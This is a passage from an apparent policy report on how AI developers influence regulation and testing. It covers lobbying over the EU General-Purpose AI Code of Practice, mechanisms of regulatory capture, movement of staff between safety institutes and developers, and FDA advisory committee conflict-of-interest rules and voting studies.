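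Everyone else took part through the working group meetings and the plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool where other participants could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Sources said the office sometimes avoided controversial questions. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of the free expression group Article 19 said participants could react to a speaker only with emojis.

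Ranking questions by votes is a reasonable way to run a call with hundreds of people, and it doesn't obviously favour developers, who had few of the votes. But it works against anyone with an unusual concern. A group that knows how a model fails speakers of one minority language may have the most useful question of the day and get only a few votes. A developer whose question lost could still raise it at the next provider workshop.

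Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own, but they got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

### The case for meeting developers separately

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Developers were indeed outnumbered, making up less than a tenth of the organisations involved. Google and Microsoft also argued in their lobbying papers that the drafts went beyond the AI Act. If true, this is a serious objection, because a code that helps companies comply with a law shouldn't add duties that legislators decided against, and the legislators had fought hard over the rules for general-purpose models in 2023.

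The Commission said it held the workshops because providers are "the main addressees of the Code". They would have to carry out whatever it required, and they know best whether a proposed test is feasible. The AI Act also did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could count as a compromise that gave civil society a place in the process and developers direct access.

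When the investigation came out, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring". Kroet quoted him in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* as saying that everyone had been able to take part equally and "through the same channels". Regnier could have defended giving providers an extra channel, but his denial that they had one contradicts the Commission's own description of the process, which gives them dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

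The extra channel also didn't need to be so private. Some 30 competitors attended these workshops and were unlikely to reveal trade secrets to each other, so protecting such secrets can't explain the privacy. The AI Office could have given the minutes to the other participants, who could then have answered the developers' arguments in the next round.

### The consultants who helped

The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to developers. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, while it was working on the Code. Accenture, which sells services built on the technology of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate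 members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings, collected questions and handled communications. Most of this work is harmless. Summarising comments is more sensitive, because 13 experts with other jobs couldn't read hundreds of long submissions closely, and an objection left out of a summary might never reach them. Nobody has presented an example of a slanted summary. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the other two firms didn't respond to the investigators' questions.

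Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied the EU's conflict-of-interest rules, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He still thought the ties might be a political problem, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them, as the Commission had asked bidders to do.

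The two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the complaint rested on EU rules requiring the Commission to reject contractors with conflicting interests. The campaigners had some reason for hope because the Ombudsman had warned in 2020 about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. In 2023, during another Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission also cancelled a competition consultancy's contract for a study on merger policy because people might see the result as biased.

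The Ombudsman doesn't seem to have published any decision on the complaint about the Code. In spring 2026 she listed three open inquiries about AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none concerned the consultants. She may have declined the case, closed it without publicity or classed it as a procurement matter.

A member of the European Parliament did get a result with a different complaint, about possible discrepancies between the Act and the Code, including on reporting energy use. The European Ombudsman closed that inquiry in October 2026. *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) contains no remedy stronger than that encouragement.

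### Large-scale discrimination, draft by draft

The best evidence on whether lobbying changed the Code concerns a risk the drafters called "large-scale, illegal discrimination". One example would be a model that marks down women when sorting job applications for thousands of employers.

| Text | Where the risk stood | What a company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | One of six named systemic risks | Assess and reduce it |
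| Second draft | Still a named systemic risk, above a new list of optional ones | Assess and reduce it |
| Third draft | On the optional list | Assess it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Final Code | An example of a risk to fundamental rights | Consider such risks, then decide whether any of them is systemic for the model |

The first draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research and large-scale manipulation, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) wanted broader wording. It argued that "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect small minorities, who most need protection. It also wanted to drop "illegal", because nobody yet knew how discrimination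 law applied to these models.

After the second draft, Google and Microsoft instead argued, in identical wording in their papers to member states, that discrimination belonged on the optional list, and the third draft put it there.

The chairs explained that risks like this one were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as data protection law. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that those laws don't cover dangers that arise in the model itself. It also cited a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues as evidence that some bias gets worse as models grow. The researchers gave language models matching texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. Larger models understood the dialect better, but their answers showed stronger hidden prejudice against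 its speakers. If that holds generally, it weakens the argument that discrimination has little to do with a model's advanced capabilities.

The final Code partly reversed this change. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their own list of systemic risks, and the Code gives discrimination as an example. The only four risks they must always assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

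The companies asked for a change and got it in the next draft. They also had good opportunities to press for it, because the chairs were due to meet both the providers and member-state representatives, who had the lobbying papers, in the week of 20 January 2025, between the second and third drafts.

The same sequence could have happened without the lobbying. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Small, old systems discriminate too, so a careful lawyer could have objected to listing discrimination without hearing from Google. Some experts also prefer a short list. Bengio's 2026 Safety Report, for example, left out bias to concentrate on emerging risks. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from a common source, but it isn't evidence about the chairs.

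Not all providers wanted the chairs' final list, either. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face objected to the selected systemic risks and favoured work on more immediate concerns over predictions about technology years away. The lobbying probably helped persuade the chairs to move discrimination, but the published evidence doesn't prove it. Settling why they moved it would require their working notes, the workshop minutes and the comments of everyone else who asked for the same thing.

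### Where the developers lost

A source at an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that the industry had also pushed back on independent external evaluation, and the third draft narrowed the requirement, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). The requirement nevertheless remained.

Under the final Code, a company whose model carries systemic risk must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing its own tests. It can go without them if the model is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it looked early enough, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. Governments that rely on companies' goodwill have no equivalent rule.

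This victory does little for the groups that cared about discrimination. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society participants pointed out that, under the third draft, outside assessors would examine only the risks the company had identified. They also warned that a company could withhold information about an optional risk from businesses that build on its model. The final Code improves on that draft, but a company can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model, and then no evaluator has to look for it.

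The developers had mixed success on copyright. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called this the "make or break" chapter in a paper, and the same non-profit source said the industry had fought harder over it than over anything else. The second draft would have required companies to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others. The third reduced this to "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about the datasets, and the final text dropped the measure. But the final text bars signatories from getting round paywalls when they collect data from the web, and requires safeguards against models reproducing protected works. Some developers refused the chapter over these terms.

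Other parts of the Code became less exact during drafting. According to the notice of the first draft, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the final text would include performance indicators where relevant, but the third draft had none. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that the final Code also had less detail on what a company's plan for managing systemic risk should contain. Developers may welcome the flexibility, but the AI Office will find it harder to show that a company has failed to meet its commitments.

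### Why signatures gave developers leverage

A voluntary code is of little use if no major developer signs it. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told the investigators. Developers also knew that the Code needed their signatures. Meta said in February 2025, before the third draft, that it wouldn't sign, and Google cast doubt on its participation. The US government added to the pressure with a letter opposing the Code, and the letter became public in April.

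In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that the Commission had made things worse by treating signatures as the measure of success. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works on AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. They reported that in June 2025 a few leading American companies met privately with the Commission and were the only participants to see the latest text. If so, those companies could bargain over the final wording after everyone else's last chance to comment had passed.

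Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using. The law applied whether or not companies signed, and the Commission could make the Code generally valid by a legal act of its own, or write replacement rules. A developer that refused to sign would also have to spend time and money justifying its own methods. These are good points, but the short-staffed AI Office had reason to want signatures, which spared it embarrassment and the work of examining each company's own system.

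By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. As it had said it would, Meta declined to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The signatories include no Chinese developers, nor Apple or Hugging Face, which were both on the list for the provider workshops.

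Google's signature suggests that its earlier doubts were partly a bargaining position. But Google signed the weaker text, and outsiders can't know whether it would have signed the second draft.

Signatories also get continued access through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Only model providers can sign, so the civil society groups that spent months commenting on the text can't join the taskforce this way.

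### Staying or walking out

Civil society groups would not be signing the Code, so they could not threaten to withhold a signature. Their participation still helped the Commission, which presented the Code as the product of an inclusive process with nearly a thousand participants. A group that stayed counted toward that total even if the chairs rejected all its proposals.

The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process. It had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and false information produced by language models, and decided that the process wasn't addressing them. Leaving let it criticise the Code without seeming to have approved it, but also meant giving up its place in the discussion of the final text.

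Others stayed because they feared a worse result. "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it," one anonymous representative said, but added that the minimum requirements might fall further if groups like theirs were absent. A company that leaves the talks has less to fear, because the Commission still wants its signature and will probably offer it concessions.

Many groups stayed and complained publicly, whereas members of NIST's consortium would have needed clearance to complain publicly. CAIDP, a policy group whose members sat in three of the four working groups, said the third draft moved further from the spirit of the AI Act. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission with "great concern" about the treatment of fundamental rights. The final Code restored some of what the third draft had removed. As with the companies' lobbying,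 the timing is consistent with the protests having had an effect but doesn't prove it.

A joint threat to leave might have been more effective, because the Commission could hardly have called the process inclusive if most of civil society had left, but organising one was difficult. Nicole Pfister Fetz, who heads the European Writers' Council, asked the AI Office for a full list of individual participants and didn't get it, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

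## How developers can steer the technical work

Google and Microsoft argued for removing discrimination from the EU Code's compulsory list, and the chairs removed it in the next draft. Many critics would call this regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when industry influence has produced a policy outcome that goes against the public interest.

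If a developer's engineer helps a government team write better prompts and the team gets a more accurate result, the company has influenced the test in a way that benefits the public. If an AI safety body drops its tests for biological risks because it has run out of money, the public loses, but this is an ordinary policy failure that no company caused. Officials and companies may also sincerely agree. For example, an official may prefer a short list of risks because it is easier to enforce, and Google may happen to prefer one too.

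Both conditions are hard to prove. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals, including innovation, legal certainty and the prevention of harm. A body that spends its whole budget on hacking tests serves some of these goals and neglects others. To prove influence, a critic has to know what officials would have done without the company, and the published evidence on the Code doesn't establish that. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues asked did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

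Most AI safety bodies aren't regulators, so one captured by developers would usually produce a weak test or a misleading report. The harm would come later, when a minister or a hospital relied on that work.

### From shutting out rivals to weakening the rules

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because the state can keep their competitors out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes, had not let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Each airline had a great deal at stake, while each passenger lost too little on a ticket to have a reason to organise.

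Later writers pointed out that many industries want weaker rules instead. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter called this "corrosive capture" in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book he edited with David Moss.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the older theory to AI. It argues that fierce competition gives the leading developers a motive to seek rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow, and that safety groups that sincerely want the same rules make the companies' case look respectable. The economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the supporters of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on principle, while bootleggers backed them because they removed legal competition.

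At the San Francisco meeting, Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing, which fits this theory but fits a sincere fear of dangerous models equally well. R Street gives no example of a developer that won a strict AI rule and used it to keep a competitor out. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study expected companies to seek weak rules or none. Using policy against competitors came up in only three interviews. One economist thought regulation hardly mattered as a barrier to entry when training a model can cost a billion dollars.

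Smaller companies lobby for themselves too. Cédric O, a former French minister who had helped found the start-up Mistral, argued for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. Some accusations of capture come from companies and investors that oppose regulation, and Wei and colleagues doubted that all of these accusations were sincere.

A large developer could steer technical work by recommending a test that takes millions of dollars' worth of computing, which a start-up couldn't pay for, or one that almost any model passes. An AI safety body would have to examine the test itself to tell which kind it had been offered.

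### Choosing what to measure

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more than any other mechanism. It means influencing which problems officials work on and how they think about them. A company can do this in technical work by supplying the default measure.

Suppose a government team has three months to decide how to test whether a model is fair to women. A developer offers a finished tool that counts how many of the doctors in the model's pictures are women. The team accepts it because a better measure would take a year to build. A model that gives women worse medical advice can now pass the test, even though nobody lied or applied pressure.

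One expert made a similar complaint, that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main goal of AI ethics when it is a tiny part of the problem. Another said companies like to keep arguments on technical details, where they have the most data, and compared this to debating military strategy with the army using the army's own statistics. Civil society groups can be present at such a debate and still be unable to contribute.

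Companies' own safety policies can also become defaults. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties the company's safeguards to its models' abilities. Some experts worried that this policy and the voluntary commitments developers made at the White House were setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues replied that self-regulation can often be beneficial. An AI safety body may have good reasons to borrow a company's measure, but it should compare the measure with at least one alternative that no developer proposed.

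The number 15 shows how widely experts shared a concern, but it doesn't measure how often agenda-setting works. Wei and colleagues interviewed the experts, mostly Americans, in January and February 2024, and chose them partly through people they knew. They excluded anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. They also showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered most, which may have prompted some of the answers. The discussion was largely about legislation, so its lessons for testing are indirect.

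### Deciding what the testers see

In nine interviews, experts raised information management, which means withholding facts from officials or sharing them selectively. Their examples included OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies saying they had no information about working conditions at their data suppliers. Companies also tell officials about their most responsible projects, which makes regulation look less necessary.

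True statements can mislead a tester. For example, a developer might run ten tests for dangerous behaviour on a new model, which fails three, and send the government a report on only the seven passes. If the AI safety body assumes these were all the tests, it will estimate the failure rate at 0 per cent instead of 30 per cent.

If the body can choose five of the ten tests at random and run them itself, it has an 11 in 12 chance of seeing at least one failure, because only 21 of the 252 possible selections avoid all three. If it repeated the exercise many times, its estimates of the failure rate would average 30 per cent.

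Even knowing that the developer ran ten tests would help, because the body could then ask about the missing three. The developer might have left them out for a good reason, such as a fault in the tests, but the body would need to see them to judge. Choosing from the developer's list also limits what the body can learn. If none of the ten tests covers long conversations, the body will have to write its own test to learn how the model behaves in them.

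### Strength of numbers

Developers can also send more people than anyone else. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the technical standards that will support the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that, of the 143 committee members it counted, 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

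National standards bodies cast the formal votes, but the committee's members write the text beforehand. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies. This came up in no other interview, so it is a weak basis for an accusation.

Research on American rulemaking gives some idea of how much influence a group can gain by outnumbering others. Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone and then issue a final version. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but found no such tendency for other groups.

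Companies may have an even larger advantage before the comment period opens. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 rules on toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). While the Environmental Protection Agency was drafting them, industry had on average more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. The EU's workshops for model providers gave companies a similar advantage.

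Neither study proves that companies swayed agencies by outnumbering other groups. Companies may have sent better data, and agencies have a duty to consider good evidence whoever sends it. But a small group that can't afford to collect data is at a disadvantage in both cases.

Industry employed 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures Wei and colleagues cite. Lobbyists mostly deal with laws and budgets, so they affect testing indirectly, for instance by influencing how much money a testing office receives.

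### Shared culture and status

Officials may also adopt companies' views because they know the people who hold them or look up to them. James Kwak, a law professor who studied how financial regulators behaved before the 2008 financial crisis, called this cultural capture. In seven interviews, experts told Wei and colleagues that the status of AI executives and engineers had this effect. Some executives present the "builders" as the only people who really understand AI and dismiss outside critics as out of date. None of the experts thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak believed financial regulators had with finance.

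The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces Britain's institute to a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies therefore had access to government from the start, but the institute has since found and reported flaws in their models.

AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has described how company culture affected his own thinking. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before entering government in 2024. At the time, he thought most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside a developer. In *Reflections on AISI*, written about two years later as he prepared to leave for a new non-profit, he called this view "a bad take" and partly blamed his "AI lab blinders". He thinks groupthink is one reason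 companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies.

This is one scientist's account, but Irving has worked for both developers and government. It shows how a government team could adopt a company's priorities without anyone lobbying for them. If most of the staff come from two or three developers, they may all overlook the same questions.

### Moving between developers and government

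A government tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found signs of this among American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners granted more patents to the companies that later hired them, and were more lenient towards other possible employers. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI testers, who are few and whose decisions are harder to compare than patent decisions.

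There have been several prominent moves since the start of 2025. As the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly reached its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025) and now heads Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*). The sequence is awkward, but it isn't evidence that she favoured Anthropic, and the public terms of the two agreements were the same.

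Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was due to move from industry into government as director of CAISI, but he lost the job within days in April 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department changed its mind during his onboarding and chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. If that dispute was the reason, the decision punished a connection with one company without limiting the influence of the others.

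Matt Clifford's case caused the most trouble. He helped to set up the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, and he chaired ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) lists him as vice chair of the institute's external advisory board in July 2025. In the late summer of 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to keep his post at ARIA, which was a paying customer of Anthropic.

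The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that a government department had approved the arrangement on condition that Clifford stepped back from any conflicting business. Five days after joining Anthropic, he announced that he would leave ARIA, but he agreed to stay until November while the government looked for a successor. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers what assessment they had made and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

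Anthropic also hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who spoke at the Network's first meeting and helped lead California's working group on advanced AI. Anthropic says he had been a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust since January 2026. All four of these cases involve Anthropic, but they are only the ones that attracted attention, so they don't show that it hires more former officials than its competitors do.

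People can also hold both a public role and business interests. In 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy, a new post. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) lists the roles that worried Transparency International EU and three other groups. Snabe chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells AI products, and sat on the boards of a company that supplies power equipment to data centres and of an investment fund with technology holdings. A campaigner also said Snabe owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September 2026, which is not a finding against him. The Commission had not yet answered the groups' June letter.

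### Paying for research

In ten interviews, experts said companies could influence policy through academics. A university team that borrows a developer's computers will tend to choose projects the developer finds useful. A company can also look for researchers who already agree with it and give them grants, professorships or seats on advisory boards. Even if these researchers are entirely honest, their careers will advance faster than those of equally honest critics. When a government body later looks for independent experts, it may find more people with the right experience among these researchers than among the critics.

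Declarations of interest can reveal the grants but not this kind of selection, because nobody lists the researchers who didn't get funding. Still, company money doesn't always prevent criticism. Large technology companies sponsor FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In June 2026 it published a paper that accused those companies of widespread regulatory capture.

### Counting capture in the news

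In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Two people read each article separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. About half of the articles contained an argument that would justify such conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

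The choice of articles greatly affected the results. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers shared stories about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits.

| | Articles from the forum | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances recorded | 79 | 170 |
| Share mentioning lobbying | 40% | 3% |
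| Share mentioning staff moving between government and companies | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The readers also found the mechanisms hard to identify. Before discussion, they marked exactly the same ones in 21 articles and had none in common in 35.

Birhane and colleagues recorded conduct whether or not it changed a policy, so their figure of 249 can't be a count of captured policies. Their list includes exaggerating what a technology can do and breaking existing laws. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, these are capture only if they lead to a policy that harms the public. Birhane and colleagues said they had not tested cause and effect, but they also wrote of the "extent and breadth of regulatory capture" and urged policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their paper is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a measure of how often capture happens.

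Funders can also influence policy through civil society groups. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* described links between Biden administration officials and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. It cautioned that these links don't mean donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. Companies choose academics in the same way. Unlike AI developers, however, few campaigners or think tanks have a product that could fail a government test.

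### Which remedy for which mechanism?

Excluding developers entirely would remove much of their influence but could make the tests worse. Irving values independent research but thinks some work, such as experiments that need full access to the inner workings of the most advanced models, is easiest inside a company. Testers who never spoke to the engineers might also attack a safeguard that the company had already replaced. A body can avoid these mistakes and still limit what developers control. Wei and colleagues suggest several remedies in what they call a preliminary list.

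| How developers gain influence | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda and supplying default measures | Bring in other outsiders before choosing what to test | Slows the work |
| Controlling information | Legal rights to documents and models, and staff who can run their own tests | Rights are of little use without enough staff |
| Outnumbering others | Pay for the time of groups that can't afford to take part | Officials must decide whom to pay |
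| Shared culture and status | Recruit from many backgrounds | Many experts doubted that any targeted remedy would work |
| Hiring officials, or supplying them | Better pay and careers in government, stricter checks on conflicts of interest | Strict rules may put off good candidates |
| Funding academics | Public grants and computing power | Expensive at the scale of the largest models |

In-house expertise helps with several of these problems. A team that can write its own tests doesn't have to accept a developer's default, and will more easily notice when results are missing. But many people with the right skills have worked for developers, so hiring them can strengthen the shared culture that a body is trying to avoid. Hiring some staff from universities, hospitals and computer security would help, as would paying enough that they don't all soon leave to work for developers.

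Legal rights to information would matter most for the British and American bodies. A developer can refuse them access to its next model, so their testers have a reason to be lenient about the current one. Without such rights, their best protection is probably a published contract that lets them choose the tests and gives the company no veto over the results.

Money creates a similar problem for private testers, because a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that developers rely on their own evaluations or on outside testers they choose. The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the developers that opt in and assign an auditor to each job, so that developers would no longer choose who audits them.

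An experiment in India suggests that this could work. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the assignment or the funding alone contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because a second auditor can measure the same chimney against a known legal limit.

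The American proposal is also weak because it is voluntary, so the developers with most to hide could stay out. Independent auditors can also be told to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed much in how employers behave. If developers help write the auditors' instructions, they could make AI safety audits just as ineffective, even without choosing the auditors.

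## Conflict-of-interest rules in drug, food, cancer and environmental advice

Agencies that regulate medicines, food and pollution have long relied on experts whom industry also pays. They can require an expert to disclose the tie, sit out a discussion or vote (recusal), or wait some years after a job ends before serving (a cooling-off period). They can also permit the expert to take part despite the tie (a waiver), offer a seat without a vote, or exclude the expert. Each rule sacrifices some expertise or trust. For American drug committees, researchers have compared members' financial ties with their votes.

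### Recusals and waivers at the US drug agency

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has about 30 advisory committees of outside experts. When one meets about a new painkiller, for example, it hears from the company that wants to sell the drug (the sponsor) and from members of the public. It then often votes on whether the FDA should approve the drug, but the agency doesn't have to follow the vote.

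Before a meeting, members of FDA advisory committees fill in a confidential form about their investments, jobs, consultancies and grants. They also declare the financial interests of their spouses and dependent children. FDA staff check these interests for links to the subject of the meeting but rely on what members tell them, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

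Federal law generally keeps members out of a meeting that could affect their own finances. The FDA can waive this rule if the member's financial interest is too small to matter, or if the agency's need for the expert outweighs the risk of bias. It must publish each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting and explain what the interest is, how large it is and why the member should take part.

In January 2025, an FDA committee discussed an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. One member owned shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing firms that the outcome could have affected. The FDA granted a waiver, saying it needed the member's expertise and the holding was unlikely to affect the member's judgement. It noted that the shares made up less than 5 per cent of the member's investments outside property.

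Recusals and waivers are both uncommon. The FDA sent 496 invitations for 17 meetings of its opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025. Conflicts led to 15 recusals, and the only waiver was the one in January. The cancer drugs committee had more of both, with 57 recusals and 24 waivers from 673 invitations up to September 2024.

The FDA is less open about ties that create only the appearance of a conflict of interest, such as a close friendship with someone who has a stake in the drug. It authorised members to take part despite such ties 123 times between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, and published none of the authorisations. Officials say ethics regulations generally forbid publishing them.

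The public also cannot read how the FDA decides whether a tie is a conflict. The agency used to publish a ten-step procedure but withdrew it for updating in 2019. By March 2026 it had not published a replacement, although a 2012 law requires one.

### What company money did to the votes

FDA committees meet in public and record each member's vote, so researchers can test whether members with ties to a company favour it. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings on drugs between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with financial interests only in the sponsor, members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors, and members with none.

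Her results are odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a member who votes yes 60 per cent of the time has odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 3, a 75 per cent chance. The last column below uses the same invented starting point of 60 per cent to show how large her estimates are.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
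|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Chance could easily explain the small difference for members with ties on both sides, but it is less likely to explain the other two results. In a panel discussion that AJMC reported, Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points.

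The difference between one tie and several makes sense. Someone who consults for a single company may lose a client by voting against its drug, whereas someone who works for the whole industry will please one client and annoy another either way. Companies also tend to hire the most respected researchers in a field, and researchers in such demand risk less by offending one company.

The study doesn't prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company will naturally ask people who already think well of its drug to join its advisory board, and they might have voted for it without being paid. The study also covers only people whom the FDA let vote. The agency had already excluded members whose conflicts it thought too serious, so the results probably don't show much about how those members would have voted.

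Two earlier studies had found no significant link between financial ties and votes. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) attributes the new finding of a link to a much larger dataset. A few months later, another paper argued that conflicts had little practical effect on vote outcomes, as Gaffney (2015) reported in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*.

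Both findings can be true. At the median meeting, about 13 per cent of those present had a conflict, or one or two people on a committee of 12. If each is 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the sponsor gains an average of 0.1 to 0.2 votes, which will decide very few meetings. But the FDA also listens to the discussion, where one well-informed enthusiast may persuade several others, and comparing votes by members' individual ties can't measure this influence.

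### Industry seats without a vote

Many FDA committees also have an industry representative, who joins the discussion but can't vote. Conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to this person, who is openly there to speak for industry. According to BioPharma Dive, representatives are meant to give the view of the industry as a whole, not that of their own employer. By law, representatives on drug committees also shouldn't be directly affected by the matter under discussion.

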